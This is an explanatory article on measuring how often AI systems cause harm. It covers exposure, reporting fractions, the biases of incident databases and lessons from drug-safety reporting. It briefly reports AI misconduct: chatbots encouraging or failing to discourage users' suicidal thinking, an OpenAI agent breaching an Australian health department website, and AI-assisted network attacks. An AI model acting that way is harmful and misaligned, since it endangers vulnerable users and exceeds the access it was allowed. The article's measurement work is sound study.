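# Estimating real rates of AI harm from surveys and voluntary incident reports

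## What is a rate of AI harm, and who counts the harms?

A rate of AI harm is the number of harms that AI systems contribute to over a stated period, divided by the number of occasions on which such a harm could have occurred. A familiar example is crashes per million miles, which regulators can calculate for self-driving cars because the companies that run them must report collisions and the miles are also recorded. For chatbots, deepfakes, hiring software and most other uses of AI, nobody outside the companies has both numbers, and often nobody has either one. Public debate relies instead on surveys that ask people what has happened to them and on databases of AI incidents, which volunteers and news-scanning software fill mainly from press coverage.

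Surveys and incident databases give very different impressions of how common AI harm is. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged three public databases and, after removing duplicates, counted 9,001 incidents worldwide between January 2016 and early September 2026. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of 3,513 UK residents, 67% reported experiencing some AI-related harm at least a few times. Two thirds of British adults is more than 35 million people, roughly four thousand times the number of incidents in the merged databases.

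Both figures can be accurate because they count different things. The British researchers asked about scams, deepfakes, false information and violent or hateful content that "may have been AI-generated", including many cases that no journalist would report. A database entry usually needs a published account of a particular event. Neither figure is a rate, and some terms must be defined before either can be converted into one.

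### What counts as a harm

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the definitions used by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to health (including mental health), property (including money and an organisation's reputation), communities or the environment. It may also be a violation of rights or a disruption of critical infrastructure. An AI hazard is an event, including a near miss, that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not.

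Unlike the OECD, the AI Incident Database (AIID), which a US non-profit runs using reports from volunteers, accepts "near harm" events as incidents. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also treat near misses as incidents and keep the word "hazard" for a flaw in a system that has not yet led to any event. They found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. A robotaxi that brakes just short of a cyclist is therefore a hazard to the OECD and an incident to the AIID. The loosest definition, and the only one that fits all the databases, is an event in which someone says an AI system contributed to harm.

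These choices change the totals considerably. In early December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which uses language models to sort news stories, held about 19,533 entries, counting incidents and hazards together. Earlier that year it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), so more than a third of the entries recorded no harm. One recent hazard entry is a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre into orbit.

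Even among events that did happen, "harm" can mean a bad output, an injured person or a financial loss. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries that the AIID added between May and July 2026. In one, a woman in Guelph, Ontario, reportedly lost $14,000 to a deepfake cryptocurrency scam. In another, a robotaxi hit an open car door and allegedly injured a San Francisco street worker. Other entries cover a name-reading system that skipped graduates at an Arizona college ceremony and a report that Discord's automated moderation wrongly banned more than 8,000 users. A count of entries gives the graduation ceremony, the injury and the 8,000 bans the same weight.

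The choice of unit can change a figure by several orders of magnitude. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US users had about 4 million conversations in 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. For the same year, they found six individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thinking in the AIID that matched their question. The larger number is rough because it applies percentages that OpenAI published about ChatGPT to every chatbot on the market. Some of the gap is presumably unreported harm, but much of it comes from comparing a count of conversations with bad replies to a count of people harmed. No one knows what share of those conversations led to harm.

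### Exposure, rate and prevalence

The harm rate is the number of harms divided by exposure over a stated period. Exposure is the number of opportunities for a harm to occur, and can be counted in users, conversations, miles driven or decisions made. The rate depends on which of these the analyst chooses. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls the lack of exposure figures the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field.

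To make those choices explicit, Mengesha and colleagues propose that anyone estimating a rate first write a question with four parts: who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as the harm, and over what period. Their question about self-harm covers conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It is how many of these conversations per calendar year include the chatbot encouraging those thoughts or failing to discourage them. Without the clause about seeking support, the denominator would be all conversations, and the rate would be tiny even though the chatbots' behaviour was the same.

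Surveys mostly measure prevalence rather than a rate. Prevalence is the share of a population that has had an experience, either ever or within some period. If someone is scammed five times in a year, a count of harms rises by five, but prevalence counts that person once. Prevalence based on whether something has ever happened to people also falls slowly when harms decline. If every AI-assisted scam stopped tomorrow, the share of people who had ever lost money to one would change only through deaths, new arrivals and forgetting. Prevalence also doesn't account for exposure, so it can rise while the technology gets safer if more people use it or encounter its products.

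### Five kinds of source

Incident databases are the best known source. Their entries come from news articles and volunteers, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that this limits them to what someone has chosen to publish or submit. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the organisations that provide or deploy AI systems had themselves reported fewer than 2% of incidents.

In a complaint system, people who are affected by a problem or notice one report it to a regulator, the police or the company itself. Wei and Heim note that Chinese rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI to give users a way to report problems. In a survey, the researcher approaches the respondents, so the answers include people who would never have filed a complaint or contacted a newspaper.

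Company records are AI firms' own logs, safety flags and account bans. Outsiders see only what the firms choose to release. For example, OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

Some laws make incident reporting mandatory. California requires every company that tests self-driving cars on its public roads to report collisions, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses these reports as a benchmark for counts based on press coverage. Similar requirements are rare for other AI systems, and the resulting reports are often closed to the public. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities, but does not require the reports to be published. The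 California and New York laws that cover the largest AI developers require reports only of catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a system.

### From harms to reports

Abraham and colleagues and Mengesha and colleagues both break a raw incident count into the same three factors: how much people use the technology, how often it does harm per use, and how likely a harm is to reach the record. With one further term for mistakes, the relation is:

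reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting fraction + false reports

The reporting fraction is the share of real harms recorded in a given database or complaint system. It can be high. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. False reports are entries that should not be counted because no harm occurred, AI had no part in it, or the same event is already recorded. Two of the OECD monitor's entries for 1 December 2026 appear to describe the same AI-assisted attack on Canadian government networks. One of them also includes a British test that had no victim, in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network.

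To see how the terms interact, suppose a chatbot has 10 million users in its first year and harms one in 10,000 of them, and 2% of those harms reach a database. In the second year, the number of users doubles, the harm rate halves, and 5% of harms reach the database because the press takes more interest. Neither year has any false reports.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (users) | 10 million | 20 million |
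| Harm rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Real harms | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reporting fraction | 2% | 5% |
| Reports | 20 | 50 |

Reports have risen by 150%, but the number of people harmed has not changed, and each user is half as likely to be harmed as before. A reader who sees only the rise from 20 to 50 reports could just as well suppose that usage and reporting had stayed the same while the chatbot became two and a half times as dangerous, harming one user in 4,000. Santoro similarly notes that a doubling in reported harms could reflect more frequent failures, fuller reporting, better detection or wider deployment.

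False reports distort both the total and the trend. If each year in the example also included 30 false reports, the totals would be 50 and 80, a rise of 60% instead of 150%, and most of the first year's reports would be mistaken. When only a small share of real harms is reported, even a modest number of false reports can outnumber the true ones.

The reporting fraction is also an average, and it can hide large differences between kinds of harm. If the 1,000 harms in year one include ten deaths, and five of those deaths and 15 of the 990 lesser harms reach the database, there are still 20 reports and the overall fraction is still 2%. But deaths make up 25% of the reports and only 1% of the harms.

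None of the terms can safely be treated as fixed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, describes how public excitement about AI raises the AIID's reporting fraction, while growing familiarity lowers it by making each failure less newsworthy. The paper's guess is that familiarity has a much larger effect. Company records have a similar problem, since a firm that spends more on detection will find more misuse even if misuse has not increased.

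### Level, trend and cause

How much harm AI does, whether that amount is growing, and whether AI is the cause are separate questions. Data that answer one may be useless for the others.

The level of harm is the hardest to get from voluntary reports, because it requires either a nearly complete count or a good estimate of the fraction reported. In the example, we can infer 1,000 harms from 20 reports only if we already know that 2% are reported. Mengesha and colleagues use database counts as a floor, reasoning that true harm cannot be lower than what is on record. That is sensible if false and duplicate entries are fewer than missing ones, which they think likely given how much goes unreported. But a floor of six cases does little to narrow down the real number. Surveys can estimate the level better for harms that are common and that people recognise, if the sample represents the population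 and respondents answer accurately.

Trends are easier to estimate than absolute rates. If the reporting fraction is stable and false reports are few, the fraction cancels out when one year's count is divided by another's, even if we don't know its value. Had it stayed at 2% in the example, the database would have gained 20 reports in each year, correctly showing no change in total harm, and dividing by the number of users would have shown that the rate had halved. But news-based counts are hard to keep consistent from year to year. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor switched to language models for classifying stories in November 2024, and its staff have been re-annotating older entries to make them comparable. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) describes the patterns in the monitor's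 data as shifts in media coverage, which is cautious and probably right.

It also matters whether a trend is in the total number of harms or in the share of conversations that go wrong. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that US conversations in which users sought a chatbot's support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The number that chatbots handled badly rose by two thirds, from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the share handled badly fell from 60% to a third.

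Showing that an AI system caused harm requires a comparison with what would have happened without it, and even a complete count of incidents doesn't provide that comparison. Santoro gives the example of a hospital that logs every clinical decision involving AI and every bad outcome that followed. The hospital could calculate an accurate rate, but it couldn't tell whether AI made patients worse off without comparing them with similar patients whose doctors worked without AI. OpenAI's 0.15% figure has the same problem. It measures the share of ChatGPT users in acute distress, and many of those people would have been in distress anyway. Survey respondents may not even know whether AI was involved. In the British survey, at least 20% were unsure, for each type of harm, whether what they had encountered was AI-generated. Mengesha and colleagues add that a full account would subtract the harm that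 AI prevents, such as a crash that a human driver would have had. Incident databases don't record prevented harms.

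## Which harms reach an incident database?

An incident database can hold only the harms that someone notices, blames on AI and makes public. The reporting fraction also depends on who looks for cases, where they look and what they count. The AIID relies on volunteers and human editors, while the OECD monitor relies on software. Both start mainly from the news, so they tend to miss the same harms.

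### How the databases work

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that the CVE programme, a public catalogue of software security flaws, inspired the database's founders. According to the database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, a research assistant, Sam Yoon, assembled the first entries by starting with links that two other people had collected, drawing search terms from them, and reading the promising results on the first three pages of Google. The founders warned that, because no law required companies to report AI failures, the collection represented "public incidents", meaning those notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover.

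Anyone can now submit a report, but few people do, so the AIID's contents depend heavily on what a handful of people read. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named contributors had sent 4,932, or 84%. The rest came from an unknown number of anonymous contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some set up keyword alerts or use translation software to search in other languages. Agarwal and Nene (2025) found in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents published as of May 2024. One of the four, Daniel Atherton, who later co-wrote the database's editorial guide, had submitted 23%.

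The editors then apply the five tests in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026): a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, actual or near harm, and adequate evidence. To judge causation, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, it is near harm when a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not when the robot detects its own fault and stops. Editors attach every article about an event to a single numbered incident record. In mid-September 2026, the newest incident on the database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page was number 1,697.

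The OECD monitor doesn't yet take submissions. It draws on Event Registry, a news platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same event into clusters. Around 1,000 clusters a day concern AI. As the OECD describes the process, a small language model discards the clusters that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and each cluster takes the label that most of its articles received. Another model writes a summary and compares it with the ten most similar entries already in the monitor to determine whether the event is new. The OECD gives the output as around 10 entries a day in one passage of its description and 30 in another.

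A third collection, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), is a public spreadsheet to which anyone can propose an entry. It held 905 entries in May 2024. Because it covers controversies as well as incidents, some of its entries would not qualify for other databases. Agarwal and Nene give the example of scientific journals publishing papers with AI-written introductions, which they judge to fall outside the OECD's definition. AIAAIC's definition of an incident requires that the event "becomes public", so it excludes harms that stay private, however serious.

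### From a harm to an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to appear in an incident database. Someone must detect the harm, attribute it to AI and make a record that survives. That record must reach a person who discloses it, the database must capture the resulting report, and the report must fit the database's scope. In their examples, a shocking reply from a US chatbot passes easily, but the harm from a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes, in a country where English is not the main language, does not.

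The chatbot harm is easier to detect because the user sees the reply on the screen. A borrower sees only a refusal, which they might have received anyway, and only someone who compares many applicants across postcodes can see the pattern.

Attribution is just as uneven. Chatbot users know that an AI system wrote the reply, but a borrower may not know that a model scored their application. People can link a harm to AI when someone tells them that AI is in use. In one AIID entry from September 2026, an AI transcription tool reportedly added a false claim of psychedelic mushroom use to an Australian patient's medical record. The patient had consented to AI transcription at the start of the appointment and so had reason to suspect the software. If the patient had not been asked for consent, the same error could easily have passed for the doctor's mistake.

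The chatbot's user can screenshot the harmful reply. The reply goes viral and the company issues a statement, which gives journalists a second source. The rejected credit applicants have only their refusal letters. The lender may hold a score for every applicant, but the evidence may disappear when it replaces the model. No applicant can afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender has little reason to disclose what it knows.

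Whether a database captures a published story depends partly on who looks for it. In its round-up for February to April 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) listed separate entries for apparent deepfake videos and adverts in Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria. Four Croatian entries have consecutive numbers, although the videos date from 2023 to October 2024. A contributor searching the region would explain that better than a sudden wave of Croatian deepfakes. Stories published in English can also take years to be added. A local television station reported in October 2022 that a Kansas police lieutenant had used a licence-plate reader system to monitor his estranged wife, but the editors did not add the case until September 2026.

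Even if a researcher noticed the credit model and published a statistical study of it, the AIID's editors would probably not accept it as an incident. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to file a statistical disparity as an "issue", a separate category for risks and patterns, unless the source identifies the events behind it. A class action that traced particular refusals to the model could qualify. The scope rules therefore exclude the kind of evidence that is easiest to produce about the credit model. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) reported a backlog of such submissions two years after the database's launch and attributed it to a definition of "incident" that was "eventy".

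The pass rates multiply across filters, so moderate differences at each stage become large ones by the end. If 90% of one kind of harm passes each of the six filters, 53% of cases reach the database. If 50% of another kind passes each filter, only 1.6% do. The reporting fractions then differ by a factor of 34, although the pass rates at each filter differ by less than a factor of two. Mengesha and colleagues do not estimate real pass rates, so these percentages are illustrative, but the example shows why the mix of harms in a database can be very different from the mix in the world.

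Merging the databases solves only part of this problem. It fills in published stories that one database has and another missed, but not harms that nobody detected, attributed, recorded or disclosed. Because all the databases miss those harms, it is also harder to estimate the number of missing cases from the overlap between them.

### Harms that leave no event to report

Incidents involving children illustrate how much a harm's chance of reaching a database depends on there being a distinct event to report. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 public reports in which an AI system harmed a minor or credibly could have. They took 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. Two researchers coded each incident by hand, assigning it at most one type of harm to the individual child. The largest group, with 475 incidents,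 concerned dignity and the way AI depicted children, including 316 cases of sexualisation and 131 of sexual exploitation. Psychological harms accounted for 409 incidents, and physical injury, death and other health harms for 85.

Sexual deepfakes are easier to discover than many other harms because they leave images and identifiable victims. In Almendralejo, Spain, in 2023, secondary school students used an app to turn ordinary photographs of classmates into fake nudes and shared them in messaging groups. A prosecutor soon became involved. Jiao and colleagues expect the databases to undercount subtle persuasion, chronic emotional problems and dependence, such as growing reliance on a companion chatbot, because these develop in private and rarely produce a single event that anyone could report.

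One of their cases shows how a slow harm can reach a database. A 14-year-old formed an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot over several months and died by suicide in 2024. The researchers coded the harm as loss of life, based on the reported outcome. A child who became just as dependent and then recovered would probably not appear in any of the three databases.

Some slow harms do appear in the data, though. The researchers coded 79 incidents as addiction or compulsive use, more than the 69 they coded as self-harm. They coded none as anxiety, desensitisation or stigmatisation, but this is weak evidence that the database misses those harms, because each incident could have only one individual harm code. The 36 incidents coded as emotional distress, for example, may well include anxious children.

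A study of database entries also cannot measure the harms missing from the databases. Every account in the collection came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none came directly from a child. The argument that harms are undercounted therefore rests on reasoning about how reports arise. I find that reasoning persuasive, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how many harms are missing.

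### Entries that inflate the count

The databases also contain entries that a count of harms should leave out, the simplest of which are duplicates. The OECD monitor gathers articles about an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that the software is likely to treat later articles as a separate event. A single death can make the news again when the family sues, the company settles or a newspaper looks back on the case. The comparison with existing summaries should catch some of these duplicates, but Mengesha and colleagues still found many more in the monitor than in the AIID.

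Late coverage also puts events in the wrong month. The OECD's list dates an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian health department website to 10 November 2026, but the breach happened in June. The November news was about the government's plan for an AI regulator.

The AIID's editors avoid most double counting by attaching lawsuits, recalls and apologies to the original incident. But Atherton and McGregor let editors keep an entry for a whole campaign, such as a propaganda operation, alongside an entry for a single episode within it. This helps people searching the archive, but anyone adding up the entries will count the episode twice.

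Trend stories, which Mengesha and colleagues call composite narratives, cause a different problem because they describe a pattern with no particular event to count. In November 2026 the OECD monitor labelled an SHL survey as an incident. The survey found that employers had asked 19.1% of US workers replaced by AI to return. Another incident, filed under Serbia, was a general account of AI-generated influencers promoting fake products, and its summary identified no particular victim. Both stories may be accurate, but each adds one to the total whether it represents thousands of harms or very few.

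The software can also produce contradictory entries. In one about a warning from Hyderabad's police commissioner, the summary mentions significant financial fraud from AI-assisted attacks, but the software's explanation for classifying the story as a hazard is that no harm has occurred.

Allegations are harder to count, because many will never be resolved. One entry on the AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers* page concerns a 15-year-old boy who died in Lebanon. His parents allege that ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal thinking and failed to intervene. His death belongs in a count of AI harms only if the chatbot contributed to it. Atherton and McGregor say that the AIID does not judge the truth of each claim, and they tell editors to keep the word "alleged" even after a settlement if the company admits nothing. A simple count gives such an entry the same weight as one that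 a court has confirmed.

Evidence for a claim is sometimes discredited, for instance when a forensic report turns out to be forged. Under the AIID's rules, editors must then revise the entry, and reclassify or remove it if nothing else supports the AI's involvement. The OECD monitor's software writes a summary of each event when it enters the list, and the OECD's published method includes no step for correcting that summary after later reporting.

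### Is a database count a lower bound?

A search by Mengesha and colleagues gives some idea of how large the overcount can be. For their question about chatbots and self-harm, a language model assessed each AIID entry and estimated how many instances of the harm the entry represented. It found two matches for 2024, both individual suicides, and 12 for 2025, which it estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 instances.

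The researchers then read the 12 entries. Six were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thinking. Three described safety tests in which testers deliberately prompted harmful replies. The other three were general statements: a warning from the American Psychological Association about Character.AI, an OpenAI statement about users who show signs of suicidal thinking, and a review of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote various harms. The OpenAI statement and the persona review produced almost the whole count.

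OpenAI's 0.15% estimate measures distress among users, not harm by the chatbot. Even as a count of people in distress, the language model's estimate of 110,025 would be far too low, since 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 850 million weekly users at the end of 2025 is about 1.3 million. By default, the language model was given only the AIID's title, short description and list of parties, so it had little basis for any estimate.

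The OECD monitor produced 77 matches for 2025. Removing duplicates and general statements left three individual cases, which the researchers counted as four harms because one could involve more than one victim.

| | AIID, 2024 | AIID, 2025 | OECD monitor, 2024 | OECD monitor, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries that matched the question | 2 | 12 | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases after inspection | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |

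Human readers also disagree about which entries match the question. When four people independently judged a sample of chatbot entries, their average agreement was 0.68, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The language model's agreement with them was slightly higher, at 0.81, though the test was very small. Matching was therefore probably not the main weakness. The enormous total came from assigning victim counts to statements that described no particular victims.

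Mengesha and colleagues nevertheless call the floor that a database supplies a "hard lower bound". It is one only if each entry is a real and separate case of the harm in question. The uninspected AIID count for 2025 does not meet that condition, so it does not show that chatbots mishandled at least 10,014 conversations. The true number may well be higher, and the researchers estimate 4 million, but that would not make the count evidence for a minimum. With a rarer harm, an inflated floor could exclude the right answer, because their statistical model rules out any value below the floor.

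Inspecting the entries gives a much smaller floor that is easier to defend. The AIID supports six cases for 2025. The OECD monitor's three may be among them, so the two databases together support between six and nine. This range assumes the allegations are true. If a court found that a chatbot had responded properly in one of the six cases, the floor would drop.

In their appendix, the researchers claim more cautiously that underreporting outweighs overcounting for most harms. In the OECD search, 77 entries contained three distinct cases, so 77 would be a valid minimum for the number of such cases only if the monitor had captured fewer than about 4% of them. That is possible for suicidal thinking, which people often keep to themselves. It is less safe to assume for deaths that lead to lawsuits and months of coverage, because the press finds a larger share of those cases and writes about each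 one more often.

The assumption that databases undercount incidents is weakest where reporting is compulsory. The US road safety regulator recorded 1,021 incidents involving automated driving systems in 2025, and it warns that different companies may report the same crash. If nearly every crash reaches the regulator, even a few duplicates could push the total above the true number.

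## How does drug safety handle unreported side effects?

Drug regulators have worked with incomplete, voluntary reports for decades. The trials done before a medicine goes on sale are too small and too short to reveal every rare or delayed side effect, so regulators ask doctors, pharmacists, patients and manufacturers to report harm they suspect a drug has caused. This is called spontaneous reporting because the regulator waits for reports instead of looking for cases. The UK runs the Yellow Card scheme, and the US has one system for drugs (FAERS) and another for vaccines (VAERS). VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, held nearly 40 million reports at the end of 2024, according to *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025).

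Voluntary reporting systems for drug side effects are meant to detect new dangers, not to measure how common they are. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori et al., 2024) describes their main goal as early detection of reactions that are rare, unexpected or slow to appear. A handful of reports can be enough. If five people develop a very rare heart rhythm disorder soon after starting a new drug, the regulator has reason to investigate, even if another 50 cases went unreported. Those 50 cases matter much more for estimating how many people the drug has harmed.

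### How much goes unreported, and why

The standard estimate of how many side effects go unreported comes from *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), a review of 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study compared the number of reactions researchers found through intensive data collection with the number reported to a local, regional or national system. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

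The median reporting fraction was therefore 6%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 2% to 18%. If 18% of reactions are reported, 100 reports represent about 560 real reactions, compared with 5,000 if only 2% are.

Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often. In 19 studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median share unreported was 85%. In five general practice studies, it was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. But in five hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was still 95%. These estimates are old, and the volume of reports has grown enormously since, but the field still uses similar figures. A 2023 review by García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, cites estimates that only 6% to 10% of reactions are reported.

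That review covered 65 studies of why health professionals don't report side effects. It sorted their reasons using the "seven deadly sins", a list that the drug safety researcher Inman drew up and named in 1976 and that later researchers have extended. Ignorance was the most common category, appearing in 86% of the studies. It included not recognising a reaction, not knowing how to report it, and believing that only serious reactions need reporting. Lethargy, which includes lack of time, appeared in 85%. Some studies also found professionals who assumed that any drug on the market must be safe (46% of studies), feared looking foolish for reporting a suspicion (45%), or thought it nearly impossible to be sure that the drug had caused the reaction (34%).

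These percentages are shares of studies, not of professionals. In the studies that mentioned ignorance, an average of 38% of respondents gave it as a reason, and the average for lethargy was 33%. None of the 65 studies described the people who didn't respond, and people who ignore reporting forms may well ignore questionnaires about them too. Training raises reporting, but the effect fades. García-Abeijon and colleagues found little change in the reasons since their previous review in 2009.

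### Comparing reports with other reports

Researchers usually find a signal in such data by looking for a drug and a reaction that appear together unusually often. *Challenges in Assessing COVID-19 Vaccines Safety Signals* explains that researchers developed this method, called disproportionality analysis, because they usually don't know how many people use a product, so they compare reports with other reports instead of with the number of users.

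In a recent example, González Mariño (2026), in *Association of Guillain–Barré Syndrome With Nonavalent Human Papillomavirus Vaccine*, examined VAERS reports from 2016 to July 2024 on people aged 6 to 29. Guillain-Barré syndrome is a rare nerve disorder that causes weakness or paralysis, and the vaccine protects against the virus behind most cervical cancers. The analysis sorts reports into four cells:

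| | Guillain-Barré syndrome | Other adverse events |
|---|---|---|
| This HPV vaccine | a = 11 | b = 14,356 |
| All other vaccines | c = 1,757 | d = 1,825,303 |

The reporting odds ratio compares the two rows:

reporting odds ratio = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = (a × d) ÷ (b × c)

There was one Guillain-Barré report for every 1,305 other reports about the HPV vaccine, and one for every 1,039 about the other vaccines, so the ratio is about 0.8. The formula for the 95% confidence interval, as given in *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited*, is:

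exp[ln(ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

The interval here runs from 0.44 to 1.44, and it is wide because a is only 11. A common rule is to declare a signal when the lower end of the interval is above 1 and there are at least three reports, so this vaccine produces no signal. González Mariño got almost the same number using a similar measure, the proportional reporting ratio, which Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) proposed in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*.

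The table doesn't include the number of doses, so the ratio would be the same whether the 11 cases followed one million doses or 100 million. The method therefore cannot produce a rate, but under-reporting doesn't distort the ratio if it affects every kind of event equally. If people had reported half as many events of every kind after the HPV vaccine, a and b would both have halved and the ratio would not have changed. But if they had reported half as many other events and just as many cases of Guillain-Barré, the ratio would have doubled to 1.6 with no change in the danger.

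A drug can also have a high ratio for an event it doesn't cause. In VigiBase, Fusaroli and colleagues found 167 reports of ischaemic stroke with insulin, against 114 expected from the rest of the database. But people take insulin because they have diabetes, which raises the risk of stroke. Among reports that listed diabetes as the reason for treatment, there were 81 strokes against 166 expected. Reports about a chatbot that people use when they are desperate would have the same problem, because its users would have more crises than other people regardless of what the chatbot did.

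Reports about one drug can hide a real signal for another. Statins, which lower cholesterol, are known to cause a severe form of muscle breakdown, and they account for so many reports of it that they raise the expected number for every other drug. When Fusaroli and colleagues removed the statin reports, a signal for the antidepressant venlafaxine first appeared in 2003 instead of 2010.

Signals are therefore a reason to read the individual reports and look for other evidence. Cutroneo and colleagues describe a review of 100 published analyses, many of which overstated the evidence that a drug caused harm or compared the safety of drugs, which the method cannot support. When other researchers compared disproportionality ratios with relative risks from clinical and epidemiological studies, they found a moderate correlation at best.

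### Measuring the share that gets through

To find out how complete a reporting system is, researchers need a second source that counts nearly every case. For US vaccines, that source is the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which links vaccinations with later diagnoses in the electronic health records of several large healthcare organisations. *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (Miller, McNeil and colleagues, 2020) divided the rate of reports to VAERS by the rate of cases in the Datalink. It called the result reporting sensitivity, which is the same as the reporting fraction.

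They did this for Guillain-Barré syndrome and for anaphylaxis, a sudden and potentially fatal allergic reaction. Some of their results, with rates per million doses:

| Event and vaccine | VAERS reports | Datalink cases | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphylaxis, measles-mumps-rubella | 1.31 | 5.14 | 25% |
| Anaphylaxis, influenza (all types) | 0.2 | 1.53 | 13% |
| Anaphylaxis, 2009 pandemic influenza | 1.6 | 2.11 | 76% |
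| Guillain-Barré, 2009 pandemic influenza, US military men aged 17–44 | 3.35 | 6.08 | 55% |
| Guillain-Barré, 2009 pandemic influenza, civilian men aged 17–44 | 0.93 | 6.08 | 15% |
| Guillain-Barré, 4-strain HPV | 0.23 | 0.36 | 64% |

Most of these figures are far above the 6% median in Hazell and Shakir's review, which fits the idea that people report dramatic events more often. An earlier study estimated VAERS's sensitivity at 68% for polio caused by the oral polio vaccine and below 1% for rashes after the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine. When sensitivities differ this much, severe events make up a much larger share of reports than of actual events.

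In the two rows for men aged 17 to 44, both groups received pandemic influenza vaccine, but the rate of Guillain-Barré reports was 3.6 times as high in the military. Miller and colleagues suggest that military policy on reporting may explain the difference. This is plausible, though the groups produced only five and eight cases, so chance may have played a part. Officials also promoted VAERS heavily during the 2009 pandemic, which might account for the 76% in the table.

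Some of the estimates are fragile. The 64% for the HPV vaccine relies on a single Datalink case in about 2.8 million doses, and a second case would have halved it to 32%. The VAERS figure also includes people who fell ill up to 200 days after vaccination, while the Datalink figure includes only those who fell ill within 42 days. For anaphylaxis after a pneumonia vaccine, one analysis gave a sensitivity of 13% and another 27%. The two analyses covered slightly different periods and defined a case differently. The 13% is based only on reports that met a standard case definition or had a physician's diagnosis, while the 27% is based on any report with a matching code.

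Reporting rates vary even more between countries. In *COVID-19 vaccine-related adverse events following immunization in the WHO Western Pacific Region*, the rate of Guillain-Barré reports after the AstraZeneca vaccine ranges from 0.93 to 11.59 per million doses. Some of that twelvefold difference may be real, but much of it probably reflects how well each country collects reports. Multiplying a raw count by a standard factor to correct for under-reporting could therefore give an estimate that is off by a factor of ten.

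### Comparing reports with chance

Another method is to compare the number of reports with the number of cases that would have occurred anyway. Guillain-Barré syndrome affects one or two people per 100,000 each year without any vaccine. Following a million vaccinated people for 42 days each gives about 115,000 person-years of observation, in which one or two cases should occur even if the vaccine has no effect. Ten reports would be hard to explain as coincidence.

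Observed-versus-expected analysis compares the number of reported cases with the number expected. *Rare cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome after COVID-19 vaccination, Germany* describes how the German regulator treats a count significantly above the expected number as a signal for further study. Before the pandemic, companies and regulators had mostly used the method to examine signals they already had. According to *Challenges and Innovations in Pharmacovigilance and Signal Management During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, the large number of vaccine reports made it a routine way to find new signals.

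The observed number of cases usually comes from spontaneous reports, so under-reporting makes a product look safer than it is. Suppose that two cases would occur by chance, a vaccine doubles the risk so that four occur, and only a quarter of them are reported. The regulator sees one case against two expected, so the vaccine appears to halve the risk. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* calls the comparison of reporting rates with background rates "a crude exercise", partly for this reason and partly because companies often have to estimate the number of users from sales.

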